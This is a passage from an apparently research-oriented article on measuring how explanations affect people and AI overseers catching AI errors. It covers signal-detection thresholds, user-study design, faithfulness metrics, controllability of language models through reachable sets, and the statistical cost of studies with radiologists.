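V_CR is the value of accepting a right output, C_FA the cost of overriding one, V_H the value of catching an error and C_M the cost of missing one. The operator should override when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. If all four quantities are equal, β* is 160/40 = 4. In the example, the operator's threshold on this scale, exp(c·d′), is about 2.3 without an explanation and 4.3 with B, so B moves it close to 4, the best value for accuracy. But if catching errors matters four times as much as accepting right outputs, β* is 1, and B moves the threshold further from it.

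The same calculation can be applied to published averages from earlier experiments. Heat maps raised d′ from about 2.6 to 4.1 for the factory workers checking circuit boards, but only from 0.79 to 0.94 for the radiologists. Explanations raised it from 0.27 to 0.35 for the used-car buyers studied by Mishra and colleagues. These figures are rough, especially for the radiologists and factory workers, who saw very few AI errors.

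*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that AI recommendations shifted people's decision threshold without significantly changing their accuracy or d′. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with simulated help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who got a recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people working alone (c was 0.19 lower), and the shift was larger if they also got an explanation (0.34). People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as those working alone. People who knew more about the task did better at it, but their knowledge had no effect on their threshold. However, d′ here measures how well people detected themes, not how well they detected the AI's mistakes, and each person made only ten decisions in the final test.

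Explanations can also make an overseer too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues had five language models check restaurant recommendations that came with accounts of how another AI had verified them. One overseer rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no account and 96% when it saw the most detailed ones. All five overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. Chen, Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the threshold for rejecting a recommendation, but an overseer that already catches nearly every error has little room to improve, so a rise in false alarms also lowers its measured sensitivity (d′). An experiment therefore needs some errors that are hard to spot.

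### Satisfaction and proxy tasks

Researchers often evaluate explanations with a questionnaire or an easier task instead of testing real decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that both methods can favour the wrong explanation. The study simulated an AI that judged whether a meal's fat content exceeded a certain percentage and was right 75% of the time. Each explanation either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

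In the proxy task, 183 people saw pictures of 24 meals with their true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. The explanations either showed similar meals or listed ingredients. People were right 64% of the time with either type, but 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, some without the AI, some with only its recommendations, and 65 with both recommendations and explanations. This time 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more.

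A company that chose by user preference would have picked the ingredient lists, even though they were worse for catching mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people got 48% of the answers right with ingredient lists and 63% with similar meals. When it was right, they got 81% with the lists and 78% with similar meals. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.83 for the lists and 1.10 for the similar meals.

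Buçinca and colleagues think the proxy task was misleading because it forced people to study the explanations. In the real task, people could ignore them and accept the recommendation. Each person saw only a few wrong recommendations, but the main results held when the researchers repeated both experiments.

Even asking people to think aloud can change the result. When 11 people did so during the real task, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision probably made them pay more attention to the explanations.

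### Faithfulness scores

Automatic faithfulness scores need no participants, so they are much cheaper than experiments with people. But there are several ways to calculate them. One test changes the inputs that an explanation ranks highly, another retrains the model without them, and a third randomises the model's weights and checks whether the explanation changes. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that an explanation method can pass some of these tests and fail others.

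*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) attributes such conflicts to tests that rest on different interpretations of an explanation's claim and use different comparisons. Its case study is the letter a US lender sends to explain why it refused credit. A test that suits such a letter may be wrong for a radiologist's heat map, because the applicant and the radiologist have different decisions to make.

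A score may also fail to predict whether an explanation is useful, as Colin and colleagues found with heat maps. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, 2021) found that automatic scores correlated poorly with the accuracy of people working with an AI. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven automatic measures with people's overall ratings. Only one measure correlated significantly with the ratings (0.31), and the other six correlations were below 0.1. However, the meal experiment showed that ratings are a weak standard too.

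Moshkovitz and colleagues propose testing whether an automatic score predicts performance on a particular task before anyone relies on it. For the pneumonia network, researchers could score several heat-map methods, measure how much each one raises radiologists' d′, and see whether the two rankings agree. The comparison requires many methods as well as many radiologists, because with only six methods a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Once researchers have validated a score, they can use it to screen new heat-map methods for the same task, but they would have to validate it again for a different task.

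### What an operator's lever can reach

An operator can't succeed if the lever is unable to produce the target behaviour. Control engineers call the set of outcomes that a lever can produce the reachable set. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, apply this idea to language and image models. For a conversation that starts from prompt x_0, the reachable set after t turns is

R(x_0, U, t) = { y : some inputs u_0, …, u_(t−1) in U lead to outcome y }

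U is the set of inputs the user can give, and y is something measurable, such as how formal the text is. An outcome is controllable if users can reach it from every starting prompt. Because a single odd prompt could make almost every outcome uncontrollable, the researchers usually require only that users can reach the outcome from a large share of prompts, such as 90%.

Nobody can calculate these sets for a large model, so the software estimates them by running many conversations with randomly chosen inputs. For one starting prompt, it needs at least

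m = max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

conversations. N is the number of possible outcomes, δ is the accepted chance of missing any reachable one, and p is the smallest share of random inputs that must produce an outcome for it to count. With ten levels of formality and δ and p both at 0.05, 104 conversations are enough. To find out what users can reach from 90% of starting prompts, with about 90% confidence overall, the software needs 57 prompts and 182 conversations for each, or about 10,400 in total. This is a lot for a person but not for a computer.

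Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a given level of formality. The user corrected each model over five turns by telling it how formal its last story had been. Without examples in the first request, none was fully controllable. With five examples, two of the three could produce every level. The models often overshot after a correction, even though each correction included both the requested level and the actual one.

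A model that can reach every outcome may still not produce the one requested, so the researchers also measured the average distance between the requested and actual levels on a scale from 0 to 1. For a larger model with 14 billion weights, the distance after one turn without examples was about 0.25, only slightly better than the 0.33 expected from random levels. Results varied by task, and one model that did badly on formality was almost perfect at producing even or odd numbers on request. Larger models were more controllable, so today's leading models may do considerably better.

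A skilled user might still produce behaviour that this test calls "unreachable", by finding a prompt that random sampling would almost never generate. The guarantees also apply only to the inputs, starting prompts and measure that the tester chose, and the number of conversations can become unmanageable when several kinds of behaviour matter at once. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) nevertheless suggests that regulators could use such results as certificates, because they come with a stated level of confidence and the conditions under which they hold.

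A controllability test doesn't require an operator to find the right input, so it would be most useful as the first step in an experiment with people. Researchers could use it to choose targets that the lever can reach, then measure how many of these targets operators reach with each kind of explanation. If operators miss targets that the software could reach, the explanation or the training may be at fault, but the hospital probably needs a different lever for targets that the software can't reach either.

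### What existing studies included

In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 617 papers, 11% (between 65 and 68) had a user study. The share was nearly 20% at two conferences on computer vision and language processing in 2025. These figures do not include a count of studies that used a sham explanation or gave participants a way to change the system's behaviour.

| Study | No explanation | Sham or empty explanation | Direct access to the system | Lever varied | Main measures |
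|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Predicting the model, correcting its errors |
| Bansal and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Accuracy when the AI was right and wrong |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Accuracy when the AI was right and wrong, trust |
| Mishra and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Right advice accepted, wrong advice rejected |
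| Colin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Predicting the classifier on new images |
| Eiband and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Trust, felt understanding, choice of meal |
| Shymanski and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Later decisions without help, satisfaction |
| Lukassen and colleagues (AI readers) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Accuracy, confidence |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | Improvement of the classifier, frustration, trust |
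| Benk and Miller | Yes | No | Partly | No | d′, threshold, accuracy, time |

None of these studies had all four groups. Only one varied the lever, and it had no sham. The studies with shams mostly measured trust, predictions or people's own decisions. Benk and Miller's participants could explore evidence without a recommendation, but they could not run new cases because the researchers had prepared the AI's output in advance.

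Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, also ran a large experiment with a placebo explanation. Feature attributions helped only marginally, and in some cases made decisions worse. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends that researchers comparing explanations test a random explanation and no explanation as well, register their plans in advance, and use more than one measure.

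### Rare errors, few experts and slow learning

The full experiment would take a lot of radiologists' time. With one operator and 200 outputs per group, explanation A's advantage of 0.52 in d′ is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers need about 680 outputs per group if 20% of outputs are wrong, and about 4,900 if only 2% are. At one minute per output, eight groups would take about 90 hours at the 20% error rate and 650 hours at the 2% rate. Real studies need more because d′ varies between radiologists.

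Researchers can save time by adding more wrong outputs to the test. This may give a fair estimate of d′, but operators who see an error in every fifth case will probably override more readily than they would if errors were rare. The best threshold also changes, from 4 to 49 when all values and costs are equal. A hospital should therefore not use override rates from such a test to predict override rates on its wards.

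If operators catch every error in a small sample, z(H) is infinite. The standard correction adds half a case to the number caught and one to the total, so 5 out of 5 becomes 5.5/6, or 0.92. The resulting d′ depends heavily on the correction. To avoid this, researchers need more errors, including some that operators miss.

Detecting that an explanation helps more with a lever than without one takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size. A hospital with a small budget could give everyone a lever and compare only the true explanation, the sham and no explanation. This would show whether the information in the heat maps helps, but not whether people would feel equally in control without a lever.

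Sham explanations could also harm patients, so researchers should test them on old cases with confirmed diagnoses. But radiologists may behave differently when no patient is waiting and there is no risk of a lawsuit. For heat maps that have passed such a test, a hospital could randomly choose which wards get them first, then compare missed diagnoses and false alarms over several months.

A long trial would also show whether people learn. Radiologists may at first study every heat map and later ignore them, or they may gradually recognise the kinds of image that confuse the network. Benk and Miller found that people who received recommendations lowered their thresholds between the first ten decisions and the next ten. A half-hour experiment can't show where those thresholds would settle after a year. The vendor may also update the network during that year, so what the radiologists have learned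 about its mistakes may no longer be true.
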